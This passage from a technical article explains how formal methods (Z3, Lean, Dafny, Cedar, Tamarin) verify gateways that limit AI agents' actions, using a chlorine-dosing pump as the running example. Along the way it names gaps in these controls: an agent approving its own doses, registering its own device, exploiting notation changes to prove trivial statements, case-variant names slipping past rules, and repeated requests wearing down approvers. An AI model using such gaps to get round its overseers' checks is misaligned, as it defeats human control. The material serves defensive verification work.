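(assert (or (<= rate 2) approved))               ; the policy permits it
(assert (not (and (>= rate 0) (<= rate 4))))     ; the requirement forbids it
(check-sat)
(get-model)
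```

Z3 reports `sat`, which means that such a dose exists, and gives an example, such as a rate of 5 with an approval. The engineer had assumed that no operator would approve more than 4. After the engineer adds that limit to the second permission, Z3 finds another example, a rate of −1 with no approval, which passes because −1 is at most 2. Once both permissions also require a rate of at least zero, Z3 reports `unsat`, which means that no dose, approved or not, can pass the policy and break the requirement.

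With small changes, the engineer can use the same query to look for a stop that the policy refuses, which would reveal the conflict with the log. The engineer can also look for a request that a new version of the policy permits but the old one refused.

Z3 is given only these lines, so it treats `approved` as a variable that may be true or false. The approval service has to check whether an operator really approved the dose. The query also covers only a single dose, and checking a series of doses requires a proof by induction or a search through sequences. Sistla and colleagues write Tether's policies in Lean, where people can prove, for example, that a policy prevents any network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, however many steps the agent takes in between. That proof relies on Tether's interpretation of each command, which Tether infers from the command's system calls.

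A solver may also run out of time. ShoreGuard's tool for checking agents' sandboxes limits each query to five seconds by default (*Policy Prover* documentation). Policy languages can reduce this problem by leaving out features that make analysis hard. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives "decidable policy comparison" as a reason for adopting Cedar. A question is decidable if some procedure can always answer it yes or no, given enough time and memory.

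### OpenShell's policy prover

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA says a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against a policy and, for some kinds of traffic, can allow a read while blocking a write through the same service. These policies combine rules about networks, files and programs. Watson (2026) argues in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* that reviewing permissions by hand breaks down at the scale of agents. One early user ran four agents, each with about 24 permitted network endpoints, and had been cross-checking the policies by hand for ways data could leak.

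The policy prover does this cross-checking with Z3. *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (Watson, posting on GitHub as zredlined, 2026) designs it to check whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write somewhere the policy's author meant it only to read. The prover translates the policy's rules, the abilities of the programs the agent may run, and the powers of its credentials into logical constraints. For example, a policy might allow only reads through GitHub's ordinary interface but also let the agent run git with a credential that permits writing. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they could let the agent write despite the read-only rule.

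The first version came with descriptions of nine programs and one outside service, GitHub. If a description omits something that a program can do, the prover can miss a leak that uses it. The prover's code for reading policy files is also separate from the code that enforces them, and reviewers found two mismatches. The prover accepted port numbers above 65,535, which the running system rejects, so it could pass an invalid policy. It also treated a working folder as present by default, while the running system treated it as absent. Watson fixed both before release, but no proof rules out other mismatches.

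OpenShell has since begun using the prover to check policy changes that an agent proposes after a sandbox refuses a request. According to a May 2026 update (zredlined, 2026), the prover checks what the change would add. If it finds nothing new to report, the system approves the change in about a second. Otherwise, a reviewer gets the evidence. An OpenShell design note also requires the sandbox's owner to have turned on automatic approval. The note lists expansions for the prover to track, such as access to the special network addresses where cloud providers often expose credentials.

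This makes the list of tracked expansions part of the policy. If the chlorine pump's agent proposed raising the daily limit from 30 L to 60 L, a prover that tracked only network access and file writes would detect no expansion, and the change could go through. Anyone who adopts the scheme for a machine has to add the machine's hazards to the list.

### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced Greenlight, a broader service that is still in preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a company chooses documents such as its procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to look for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change,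 the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

Approved rules go to a gateway or sandbox that the agent can't alter. One option is the AgentCore Gateway, which blocks every tool until a policy allows it. Its policies are written in Cedar, which AWS chose partly because automated tools can analyse it.

Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. At the waterworks, an agent might have permission to request doses above 2 L/h and to post in the system where operators record approvals. Either permission is harmless alone, but an agent with both could approve its own doses.

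The analyst Frank Dickson gives the most detailed account of Greenlight's limits in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Dickson says Greenlight searches every order in which an agent might call its tools and supports rules that depend on what has already happened in a task. Such rules would cover the pump's daily total, which a check of single requests can't. But the analysis assumes that each tool reports its own actions correctly, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a rule about "pump-1" might not apply to "PUMP-1". The permission check covers only the gateway the user names and doesn't rule out the agent having access to another. Greenlight also leaves some questions unanswered. Dickson found all of this in AWS's own documentation and praised the company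 for publishing it.

Greenlight can help show that a set of rules is consistent and that no modelled sequence of calls breaks them. "No other route" and "command unchanged" need other evidence, and Greenlight can't show whether the company chose the right rules. Another analyst in the same report, Shashi Bellamkonda, points out that a finance department can set a cap on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers still needs a person to interpret it.

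### When the requirement is wrong

A solver such as Z3 compares two formal statements, the policy and the requirement, and either may misrepresent what people want. If an engineer types 40 instead of 4 in both, the solver will find no conflict. Language models increasingly draft both statements, and they make subtler mistakes.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an example from a benchmark. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the statement into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the studies they cite report the same problem on a larger scale. Lean accepted 89.5%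 of one agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% of the translations were faithful to the original.

One precaution is to keep whoever writes the requirement from seeing the code. Moon and Varshney had a language model derive its safety property from a description of the interface alone, so that it couldn't just restate what the program did. This helped in one of their two test programs. The trivially true property that passed Dafny and the three automatic checks came from a model that could see the code and left a field unfilled. The model that couldn't see the code filled in that field, using it as a stand-in for one of the program's own fields, so its property had some content. Four runs on two small programs are weak evidence, but the precaution takes little effort, and people who write requirements can follow it too.

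A solver can also check whether the condition in a requirement is ever met. For example, the requirement "every released dose above 4 L/h has two approvals" is true of the pump's gateway because the gateway never releases a dose above 4 L/h. If an engineer asks Z3 for a dose above 4 L/h that the policy permits, Z3 reports that none exists, and the engineer learns that the requirement adds nothing.

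## How is it proved that the gateway releases only permitted commands?

To state the central theorem about a gateway, let s be its state, which includes the latest flow reading and the unused approvals, and let c be a command.

```
for every s and every c:   releases(s, c) → permits(s, c)
```

`releases` describes what the program does, `permits` describes what the policy allows, and the arrow means "implies". So if the gateway releases a command in some state, the policy permits that command in that state. We can call this the *release theorem*. Its two sides need separate definitions, because an engineer who copied the program's own test into `permits` would prove only that the program follows that test, which may not match the policy.

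### Rule 1, case by case

Rule 1 of the pump's policy, that the rate is between 0 and 4 L/h, doesn't depend on the state. Suppose the gateway stores rates as whole tenths of a litre per hour, so that 40 stands for 4 L/h. In Lean, the program and its theorem look like this:

```
def gate (r : Int) : Bool :=
  if r < 0 then false
  else if r > 40 then false
  else true

theorem release_ok (r : Int) (h : gate r = true) :
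    0 ≤ r ∧ r ≤ 40 := by
  unfold gate at h
  split at h
  · contradiction
  · split at h
    · contradiction
    · omega
```

The hypothesis `h` is that the gateway released the command. The proof has one case for each of the three paths a rate can take through `gate`.

- If r is below 0, `gate` returns false. That contradicts `h`, so no released command took this path.
- If r is above 40, `gate` also returns false, with the same contradiction.
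- Otherwise both tests failed, so r is at least 0 and at most 40, as the theorem requires.

If the programmer had typed 400 instead of 40 in `gate`, the last case would establish only that r is at most 400. The arithmetic procedure `omega` couldn't derive r ≤ 40 from that, so Lean would reject the proof.

A gateway that returns false for every rate satisfies the release theorem too, since it never releases anything. So does one with a smaller mistake, such as `r ≥ 40` where the programmer meant `r > 40`, which refuses a legitimate dose at exactly 4 L/h. To rule these out, the engineer also proves the converse:

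```
for every s and every c:   permits(s, c) → releases(s, c)
```

The converse, that the gateway releases every permitted command, is false for the mistaken gateway, because it rejects a rate of 40, which the policy permits. The converse is true for the correct gateway, because a permitted rate is neither below 0 nor above 40, so it reaches the last line of `gate`, which returns true.

The pump needs both theorems. Without the release theorem, the agent could add too much chlorine, and without the converse, the gateway could refuse every command to dose, or every command to stop. Together, the theorems determine the gateway's decision on every command in every state, so two gateways that satisfy both for the same policy always agree, even if their code differs.

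The proof for all four rules has the same structure but more cases. The daily limit and the approvals also require a proof that the gateway keeps its records correctly, because a gateway that checks the limit correctly can still release too much if its recorded total is wrong.

### An agent that may send anything

The release theorem concerns a single decision. In service, the agent sees the gateway's answers and chooses its next command accordingly, perhaps for months. Moon and Varshney cover the whole exchange with their procedure that has no body. Adapted to the pump, it looks like this in Dafny:

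```
datatype Action = Dose(rate: int, minutes: nat) | Stop

method {:extern} NextAction() returns (a: Action)
```

In Dafny, the rest of the proof can assume only that `a` is a `Stop` or a `Dose` with some whole-number rate and duration, so it must hold whether the rate is 30, −5 or ten billion. Verification engineers call this arbitrary assignment *havoc*.

The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it holds even for an agent with a memory, a plan and a copy of the gateway's source code. It also holds for an agent that chooses at random, since each of its runs produces one sequence.

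Moon and Varshney's theorem links two descriptions of the software around the agent, a simple model M and a more detailed system I. In both, an action a that arrives in state s produces an event e and a new state s′. Each has its own version of the policy, Π_M or Π_I. An engineer pairs states of M with states of I, and events of M with events of I, then proves three conditions.

- R1: The starting states of M and I form a pair.
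- R2: Whenever two states form a pair and I can take a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action. The two events form a pair, and so do the two new states.
- R3: If M's step obeys Π_M, the matching step of I obeys Π_I.

The engineer also proves that M obeys Π_M at every step, whatever actions arrive. It follows that I obeys Π_I at every step, with any agent.

The proof follows a run of I from its beginning. By R1, M can start in a paired state. By R2, M can match the first step, which leaves the two systems in paired states again, so M can match the second step, and so on. This produces a run of M with exactly the same agent actions. M obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, including this one, so by R3, I also obeys the policy at each step.

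For the pump, M might express rates in litres per hour and I in tenths of a litre per hour. The engineer pairs the event "release at 3" in M with "release at 30" in I. If the program multiplied by 100 instead of 10, it would emit 300 and no paired event would exist, so the proof of R2 would fail. But an engineer who made the same mistake in the pairing and in Π_I could get a valid proof about the wrong quantity. Moon and Varshney therefore include both in the trusted base.

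The proofs also rely on the parser, but only to deliver some value of type `Action`. If it misreads a 3 as a 2, the gateway checks the 2, so the pump may run at the wrong rate but not at a forbidden one. The theorem applies to the real pump only if every effect the agent can have appears in the model as an event, a condition called complete mediation.

The policy determines whether the theorem also guarantees that the gateway releases permitted commands. The pump's formula requires the gateway to release every stop command, but the three rules Moon and Varshney proved for the PocketFlow framework contain no such requirement, so software that rejected every action would satisfy them.

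### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow describes an agent's work as a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified two workflows, one in which the agent reads files and one in which it looks up documents before answering. They ran their system twice on each workflow, once with the code hidden from the model that wrote the safety property and once with it visible.

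Language models did most of the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote specifications and proofs. When a proof failed, a repair step could edit the proof but not the policy, so it couldn't succeed by relaxing the policy. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes). Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow.

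These times come from a very small framework with four kinds of action. Production frameworks may have dozens, and each kind adds cases to the proof. Moon and Varshney leave testing a framework of that size to future work.

The guarantee would mean little if the policy permitted a shell command. Suppose the waterworks adds `Shell(text)`, which runs any command on the agent's computer, and the policy permits it. The release theorem still holds, because the gateway releases only events that the policy permits. But the text could be a script that contacts the pump's controller and sets the rate to 9 L/h. Enforcing rule 1 would require determining what an arbitrary script will do, which no program can do in general. The waterworks would do better to replace `Shell` with the few actions the agent needs, such as reading the pump's log.

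### Cedar: proofs about a model, tests of the program

In Cedar, the open-source policy language from AWS, the pump's limits on the rate could look like this, with rates again in tenths:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"dose", resource)
when { context.rate >= 0 && context.rate <= 40 };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"dose", resource)
when { context.rate > 20 && !context.approved };
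```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what they want to act on, and the context carries further details. Cedar allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. An unapproved dose at 3 L/h satisfies both policies above, so Cedar denies it.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of the engine and seven properties proved about it. The modeled engine denies any request that satisfies a forbid policy or satisfies no permit policy, and the order of the policies doesn't affect its decision. When it saves time by looking only at policies relevant to a request, it reaches the same decision as if it had looked at all of them. All the model's functions finish.

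An engine that denied every request would satisfy every property on the list, so the list doesn't guarantee that permitted requests are allowed. That guarantee comes from the model's definition, a single if-statement that returns "allow" when at least one permit is satisfied and no forbid is. The definition is only a few lines long, so anyone who can read Lean can check it.

If a policy causes an error while Cedar evaluates it, Cedar treats the policy as not satisfied and ignores it. Suppose the forbid policy above had `approved` misspelt as `aproved`. A request at 3 L/h would cause an error because the context has no such field, so Cedar would skip the forbid policy and allow the unapproved dose. The theorem that a forbid overrides a permit would still hold, because the request never satisfied the forbid. Cedar's validator is designed to catch such mistakes by comparing policies with a schema,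 which lists the fields a request may have. Another of the seven theorems is that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. This protection works only if someone runs the validator and the requests follow the schema.

The theorems are about the Lean model, but Cedar's users run a separate program in Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues considered using the Lean code itself, but rejected this because few developers know Lean and they would have had to debug the C code that Lean generates. They also found the tools for proving properties of Rust code too limited. Instead, they use differential testing to compare the Rust program with the model. Every day they generate millions of policies and requests, send each to both versions, and check whether the answers differ.

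Random inputs are mostly useless because a random policy tends to mention fields that don't exist and fails at once. The developers' generator therefore builds a schema first, then policies and requests that fit it. Even so, about a third of the conditions were just "true" or "false", so the developers had to write another generator.

| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 found | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
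| Comparing Rust with the model | 10 found | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 found | The parser misread some text patterns |
| Both kinds of random testing | 9 missed | The Rust code handled the `in` operator incorrectly |

The nine misses also include the bug that kept the validator from finishing, because random testing was very unlikely to produce an input that triggered it. The developers found it when they had to prove that the validator always finishes. The `in` operator decides whether somebody belongs to a group, so a mistake there could let the wrong person through even though all seven theorems held for the model. In Moon and Varshney's terms, Cedar has a universal guarantee for its model and at best a distributional one for the program that makes the decisions.

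Comparing the Rust code with the model also exposed errors in the model. In one case, the model wrongly rejected "::" in an IP address, which the Rust code handled correctly. Because people can run the model, they can find such errors more easily than in a specification they can only read.

The model has 1,673 lines, about a tenth as many as the Rust code, and its proofs take another 5,714. Most of the proof lines concern the validator. The developers started in Dafny. According to Cedar's proposal to switch to Lean, proofs about the validator needed more detail than suits Dafny's automation. AWS says it releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

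The trusted base includes Lean's proof checker, though several programs can now check Lean proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, part of a public comparison of checkers, lists several that accept Cedar's whole Lean development, some within about ten seconds. A false proof would go undetected only if all of them wrongly accepted it.

AWS has also extended the proofs to the solver queries that check policies before deployment. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that subtle mistakes in translating a policy for a solver can silently produce wrong answers and are hard to find by testing alone. SymCert provides a translation proved correct in Lean. Someone who uses it to check whether any unapproved dose above 2 L/h can get through still has to trust the solver, but not the translation.

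### AWS's own engine: a proved replacement

AWS also has an older authorization engine, which controls access to more than 200 of its services and handles over a billion requests a second. After about a decade, its developers found it hard to be sure that a change wouldn't disrupt some customer. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS replaced it with a verified engine.

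The team wrote the new engine in Dafny and proved that each of its main procedures returns the same answer as its specification on every input. This equality implies both the release theorem and its converse. The replacement took four years. About a third of the effort went into the specification, proofs and code, about a third into a compiler, and about a third into testing, so the proofs alone took less than a third.

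A policy in this engine can refer to file names through patterns such as `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any text. The specification tries every possible length for the star, which is easy to understand but can take exponential time. The production code instead uses a loop that takes quadratic time at worst. The procedure containing this loop has 220 lines, about half of them annotations that help Dafny prove that the loop and the specification agree on every pattern and every text.

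The project has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. A further 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and Dafny assumes these descriptions are correct. The proofs were also hard to maintain. At one stage, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, sometimes an unrelated one, delaying releases by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the most fragile proofs to rely less on the solver's automation, which reduced the number of fragile proof obligations from 41 to 4.

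The hard part of verifying a replacement engine is knowing what to prove. The new engine had to behave exactly like the old one, but nobody had written down everything the old one did. As a sanity check, the team proved 52 facts about the specification, such as that a denial overrides any number of permissions. They also compared the specification with the old engine on generated inputs and found 13 differences.

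Then the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, without using its answers. They started in 2023 with 0.1% of the sampled traffic and raised the share to 100% over eight versions. This exposed seven more mismatches. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, assuming they would never matter, but occasionally they did. All seven mismatches came from the specification, which the code had matched all along, and none came from the proofs or the tools.

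The last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, and AWS put it into service in 2024. By the 3/n rule, that many matches give 95% confidence that fewer than three in 10¹⁵ similar requests would get a different answer. At a billion requests a second, that limit would allow up to about one different answer every four days. AWS kept the old engine running in the background for another month, found no differences, and switched it off.

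The new engine is also about three times as fast, with average response time down 65% across services. On four busy services, the slowest 1% of responses improved by 83%. The proofs contributed because the team could try an aggressive optimization and use Dafny to check that the answers stayed the same.

The production system runs Java code that a purpose-built compiler generates from the Dafny code. Nobody has proved that compiler correct, but the team tested it against Dafny's standard compiler on random programs, which revealed several bugs, and made its output readable enough for engineers to review. Chakarov and colleagues argue that compiling the Dafny code this way still ties the program to its specification more closely than Cedar's method, in which people write the Rust by hand. Dafny's verifier and standard compiler are also large programs that users normally trust without proof.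 *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents versions of both that are proved correct for part of the language.

### A proof with every command

In all three projects, engineers prove something about the software once and the agent sends ordinary commands. In the gateway that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, which they call an *Airlock*, each command needs its own proof, and the policy author doesn't write rules about commands at all. The author writes a contract, which states what must stay true, and a model of each tool, which describes everything that could happen while the tool runs. From these and the agent's current view of the system, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove:

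```
for every state that fits the agent's view and obeys the contract:
    the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and
    every outcome it allows obeys the contract
```

Without the first condition, the statement would be trivially true of any command with no outcome in the model, so the Airlock would run that command without any information about its effects.

Suppose the contract limits added chlorine to 4 mg/L. The flow is now 150 m³/h and, in the pump's model, can fall by at most 10 m³/h each hour. The agent proposes dose(3, 600), a ten-hour dose. By the end, the flow could be down to 50 m³/h, which would raise added chlorine to 6 mg/L. The statement that the dose meets the contract is therefore false, and the agent can't prove it. During dose(3, 450), a 7.5-hour dose, the flow could fall only to 75 m³/h, which would give exactly 4 mg/L. The statement is then true, and the agent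 could probably prove it with Lean's built-in arithmetic.

An ordinary gateway could enforce the same limit if someone first worked out the formula, 100r / (Q − m/6) ≤ 4, with r in litres per hour and m in minutes. Ciliberto and colleagues' approach moves that work from the policy author to the agent, which helps most when the exact rule is hard to derive.

Their own example of the benefit is less convincing. A family gives an agent 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A policy that caps each night at 600 euros keeps spending within the budget, but it refuses a plan with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which is also within the budget. A gateway that kept a running total, as the pump's does, would accept that plan without any proofs from the agent.

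More generally, given the tool models and what the agent can see, no gateway can safely release a command unless the statement above is true. So the Airlock can release every command that a safe policy engine would release, if the agent finds the proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove, with a version in Lean, that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, even while a command is running and whatever the agent sends. The proof rests on four assumptions:

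- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include everything the tools can do.
- The contract starts in a state that obeys it, and the Airlock's own control routine keeps it that way between commands.
- The Airlock runs as designed.

The agent must also have no way to act except through the gateway, or the tool models would need to cover everything it might do on its own.

The Airlock itself must write the statement to be proved. If the agent could supply the statement, or change the notation that gives it meaning, the agent could reduce a hard statement to "True" and prove that instead. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited notation changes in a Lean submission system this way.

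Conditions can also change while the agent looks for a proof. The agent therefore states how many rounds of the control routine may pass before its command runs, and proves that the command is safe after any number of rounds up to that limit. If it exceeds that limit, it has to start again. Nobody has measured how often agents would find proofs in time, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave this to later work.

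### What each approach requires

| | PocketFlow proof | Cedar | AWS's older service | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy author writes | A formal policy on actions, events and states | Permit and forbid policies, and a schema | Allow and deny policies | A contract and a model of each tool |
| The agent sends | An action | A request | A request | A command with a proof |
| The proof covers | Every sequence of actions, for a model of the framework | Every request, for a model of the engine | Every request, for the engine's Dafny code | One command at a time, for all outcomes in the tool's model |
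| Trusted without proof | Dafny and its compiler, the parser, the pairing of events | Lean's checker, the Rust code's match with the model | Dafny, the special compiler, the description of Java's libraries | The proof checker, the Airlock's software, the tool models, the agent's isolation |

Cedar is the easiest for policy authors because they can write the pump's limits without using formal methods, but its theorems don't cover the water. The Airlock's contract can cover the water, but someone has to describe how fast the flow can fall. If the flow falls faster than described, for example because a burst main halves it in a minute, a valid proof will not prevent an overdose.

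The approaches also differ in when a missing proof causes a delay. Engineers who can't complete a proof about an engine can postpone its release, but when an agent can't find a proof for a dose, the dose is held up while the chlorine level falls. A stop shouldn't have to wait for a proof either. Ciliberto and colleagues' control routine could handle stops, because it is proved safe before the contract starts and the Airlock can then run it without any input from the agent.

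## How are running totals and one-use approvals proved?

The release theorem covers one decision and takes the recorded total as given. The total can go wrong when the gateway handles two requests at once. Suppose the pump has added 26 L today and two requests for dose(3, 60) arrive together, each for 3 L and each with its own approval.

| Step | First request | Second request | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
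| 1 | Reads 26 | | 26 L |
| 2 | | Reads 26 | 26 L |
| 3 | 26 + 3 ≤ 30, so writes 29 and releases 3 L | | 29 L |
| 4 | | 26 + 3 ≤ 30, so writes 29 and releases 3 L | 29 L |

Both decisions were correct for the total each request read, but the pump delivers 32 L against a limit of 30 L. The record shows only 29 L, so the gateway would still allow another litre.

Programmers call this a race, and it happens in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of AI agents overrunning spending limits, mostly on calls to language models. Eleven involved a race of this kind, in which one agent hands work to several others that share its budget. When Khan reproduced the race, the agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock around the counter and in none with one.

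### Checking and recording in one step

The proof needs two facts: the recorded total never exceeds 30 L, and the gateway records every dose before releasing it. Let R be the recorded total, P the volume of recorded doses that are still waiting, and A the volume actually released. The gateway takes two kinds of step:

```
reserve(v):  if R + v ≤ 30, add v to R and to P; otherwise refuse
release(v):  for a dose waiting in P, move v from P to A
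```

The invariant is R ≤ 30 and A + P ≤ R.

- At the start of the day, all three numbers are 0.
- `reserve` has just checked that R + v is at most 30. It adds v to both sides of A + P ≤ R, so that still holds.
- `release` moves v from P to A, which leaves their sum unchanged.

Since P is never negative, A ≤ R ≤ 30. This holds for any number of requests in any order, provided that `reserve` is *atomic*, meaning that nothing else can change R between the comparison and the addition. Otherwise the proof would fail at the addition, because R + v ≤ 30 must hold at that moment, and the comparison establishes only that it held earlier, when the request read R.

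A lock can make the step atomic, and so can a database. With one row for each day, the gateway could send this instruction:

```
UPDATE totals SET used = used + 3
WHERE day = '2026-12-05' AND used + 3 <= 30;
```

The gateway releases the dose only if the database reports that it changed a row. The database then joins the trusted base.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves the same invariant for any budget, no matter how many agents share it or how often they retry, but the theorem covers only the budget of a single task. Two tasks with 30 L each could pump 60 L in total, so the waterworks has to attach the limit to the pump.

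Agents can also divide an allowance among themselves. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for doing this, the giver loses whatever the receiver gains. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could gain 10 units by transferring −10. The pump's counter had the same flaw, which allowed Dose(2, −600).

### When the gateway crashes halfway

Suppose the gateway records a 3 L dose and crashes before releasing it. If it keeps the recorded total R on disk and the pending amount P only in memory, the crash resets P to 0 and leaves R unchanged, so A + P ≤ R still holds, where A is the amount actually released. The day's remaining allowance is 3 L smaller than it needs to be, but the pump can't exceed the limit. If the gateway released doses before recording them, a crash between the two steps would leave 3 L uncounted.

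After a restart, the gateway's records show the dose but may not show whether the pump received it. If the gateway sends the dose again, the pump may add 6 L with only 3 L on record. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that saves both the reservation and the intended call before sending anything. If the outcome is unclear, the gateway keeps the reservation pending until the outcome is settled, instead of blindly resending the call. *Agent libOS* (2026) releases a reservation only when the operation definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum amount as used.

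An error message, like a crash, can leave it unclear whether the pump ran. A timeout may mean that the pump never received the command, or that it ran and its reply was lost. If the gateway restored 3 L to the allowance after every timeout, a fault that blocked replies would let the agent deliver dose after dose without using any allowance. An attempt should therefore count against the allowance even if it appears to fail.

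The drawback is that ten failed attempts at 3 L each would use up the whole day's limit without adding any chlorine. Too little chlorine is also a hazard, so an operator needs a way to restore the allowance after checking the level in the solution tank.

### Approvals that work once

A one-use approval is an allowance of one use, so the same reasoning applies. It also has to name the exact command, expire, and be impossible for the agent to forge. European payment rules similarly require the code a customer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

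Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway on this principle. Applied to the pump, it would work as follows:

1. The agent requests dose(3, 60). The gateway stores the command and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents.
2. The gateway shows the command on the operator's phone, in words that the gateway has generated from the stored command.
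3. The operator approves, and the phone signs the hash together with a number that identifies this approval.
4. The gateway verifies the signature. When the agent asks to proceed, the gateway marks the approval as spent in one atomic step and runs the stored command.

If the agent comes back with dose(3, 90), the hash differs and nothing runs.

Many existing tools lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks for running agents and could test the link between approval and command in eight cases. In four of them, the command could change after approval. In five cases, restoring an earlier saved state let one approval run a command twice. A gateway restored from a backup has the same problem, because the backup doesn't show which approvals the agent has used since.

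A single-use token may not prevent an approval from being used twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the agent asks again. If the system records only that the first token is spent, it may issue a second one for the same permission, and another $500 leaves the account without any attacker being involved. In 10,152 simulated runs with unclear outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent call 39.8% of the time, and 58% when the confirmation was lost.

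Their remedy attaches the limit to the user's decision. The system keeps one permanent record for each combination of action and confirmation, and asking again returns the existing record. Before acting, it marks the record as "prepared" in an atomic step, so only one of several simultaneous requests can proceed. Xu and colleagues tested two versions, one that gave the agent a signed token and one that kept everything on the server. Both prevented every repeat, so the protection came from the permanent record.

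The system also has to recognize when two calls mean the same thing, such as dose(3, 60) and dose(3.0, 60). In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs the system missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

None of this guarantees that the action happens only once. After a crash, the system may have to repeat a prepared call, and the receiving device must recognize the repeat and ignore it. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software, no action happened twice when the device did this, but duplicates appeared when it didn't. For the pump, one solution is to send "run at 3 L/h until 15:00" instead of "run for 60 minutes", because repeating the first command has no further effect.

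Approvals can also undermine a running total. In the Agent Payments Protocol, a user authorizes purchases through a *mandate*, which carries a digital signature and an expiry time, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). Kodathala and colleagues found that the protocol's reference software enforces a mandate's budget across several payments only if the developer using it stores and adds up earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both go through, even if their sum exceeds it.

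*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proof by Parakhin that when permissions lapse only with time, the number of unauthorized operations can grow with the agent's speed. A limit on the number of uses prevents this growth. The pump's approvals need an expiry time as well as a use limit, because a dose that made sense in the morning may be a mistake by evening.

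### What the records prove and what cryptography adds

The four properties of an approval need different kinds of evidence.

| Property | What a proof can establish | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Used once | The gateway never spends the same record twice | Storage that keeps every write, and atomic steps |
| Exact command | The gateway runs only the command whose hash the phone signed | Different commands have different hashes |
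| Unforgeable | The gateway accepts only valid signatures from registered phones | Nobody can sign without the key, and the agent can't steal the key or register its own phone |
| Expires | The gateway refuses an approval after its deadline | A correct clock |

A theorem prover such as Lean can prove the first property by induction, with no cryptography. For messages between the agent, the gateway and the phone, engineers often use a protocol prover such as Tamarin. It takes a description of the protocol, its cryptography and the desired properties. According to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), it sets no limit on the number of sessions or messages.

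Tamarin assumes that cryptography is perfect and that an attacker can read, delete, alter and invent messages on the network. Tamarin Prover's *Cryptographic Messages* explains that the tool treats messages as symbolic expressions instead of strings of bits. A signature is an expression that the attacker can build only with the key. The attacker in the model can't guess the key or exploit a weak hash function.

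In Tamarin's notation, single use looks like this:

```
lemma single_use:
  "All id #i #j. Execute(id)@i & Execute(id)@j ==> #i = #j"
```

If the approval `id` leads to executions at times i and j, then i and j must be the same time.

Kodathala and colleagues proved this property for a model of their gateway in which the agent may send anything, and the proof needed no assumptions about people. To prove that the operator really approved the executed command, they needed three assumptions: the operator relies on the gateway's description of the command instead of the agent's, only the phone's owner can register it, and the approval page displays the same command that the phone signs. When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Without the second, for instance, the agent registered its own device and approved its own commands.

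Whether the first assumption holds depends heavily on what the approver sees. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to act as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. In a separate test with simulated human approvers, an agent that sent repeated requests got a harmful one approved 45–60% of the time, even though the gateway limited the number of requests.

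The Tamarin model leaves out expiry because each approval already has a unique number that prevents reuse. The model is also separate from the gateway's code, which is about 5,600 lines of Python. If that code read an approval and marked it as spent in two separate steps, two requests could use the same approval, and the proof would still be valid.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

Agenra's proofs are closer to the running program because they cover many of the functions in the compiled Lean core that checks each call. The core marks the allowance and any approval as used before the tool runs, and restores neither if the tool fails. An approval covers one exact call with particular stored values, so if the agent produces an identical text again, the new copy needs a new approval.

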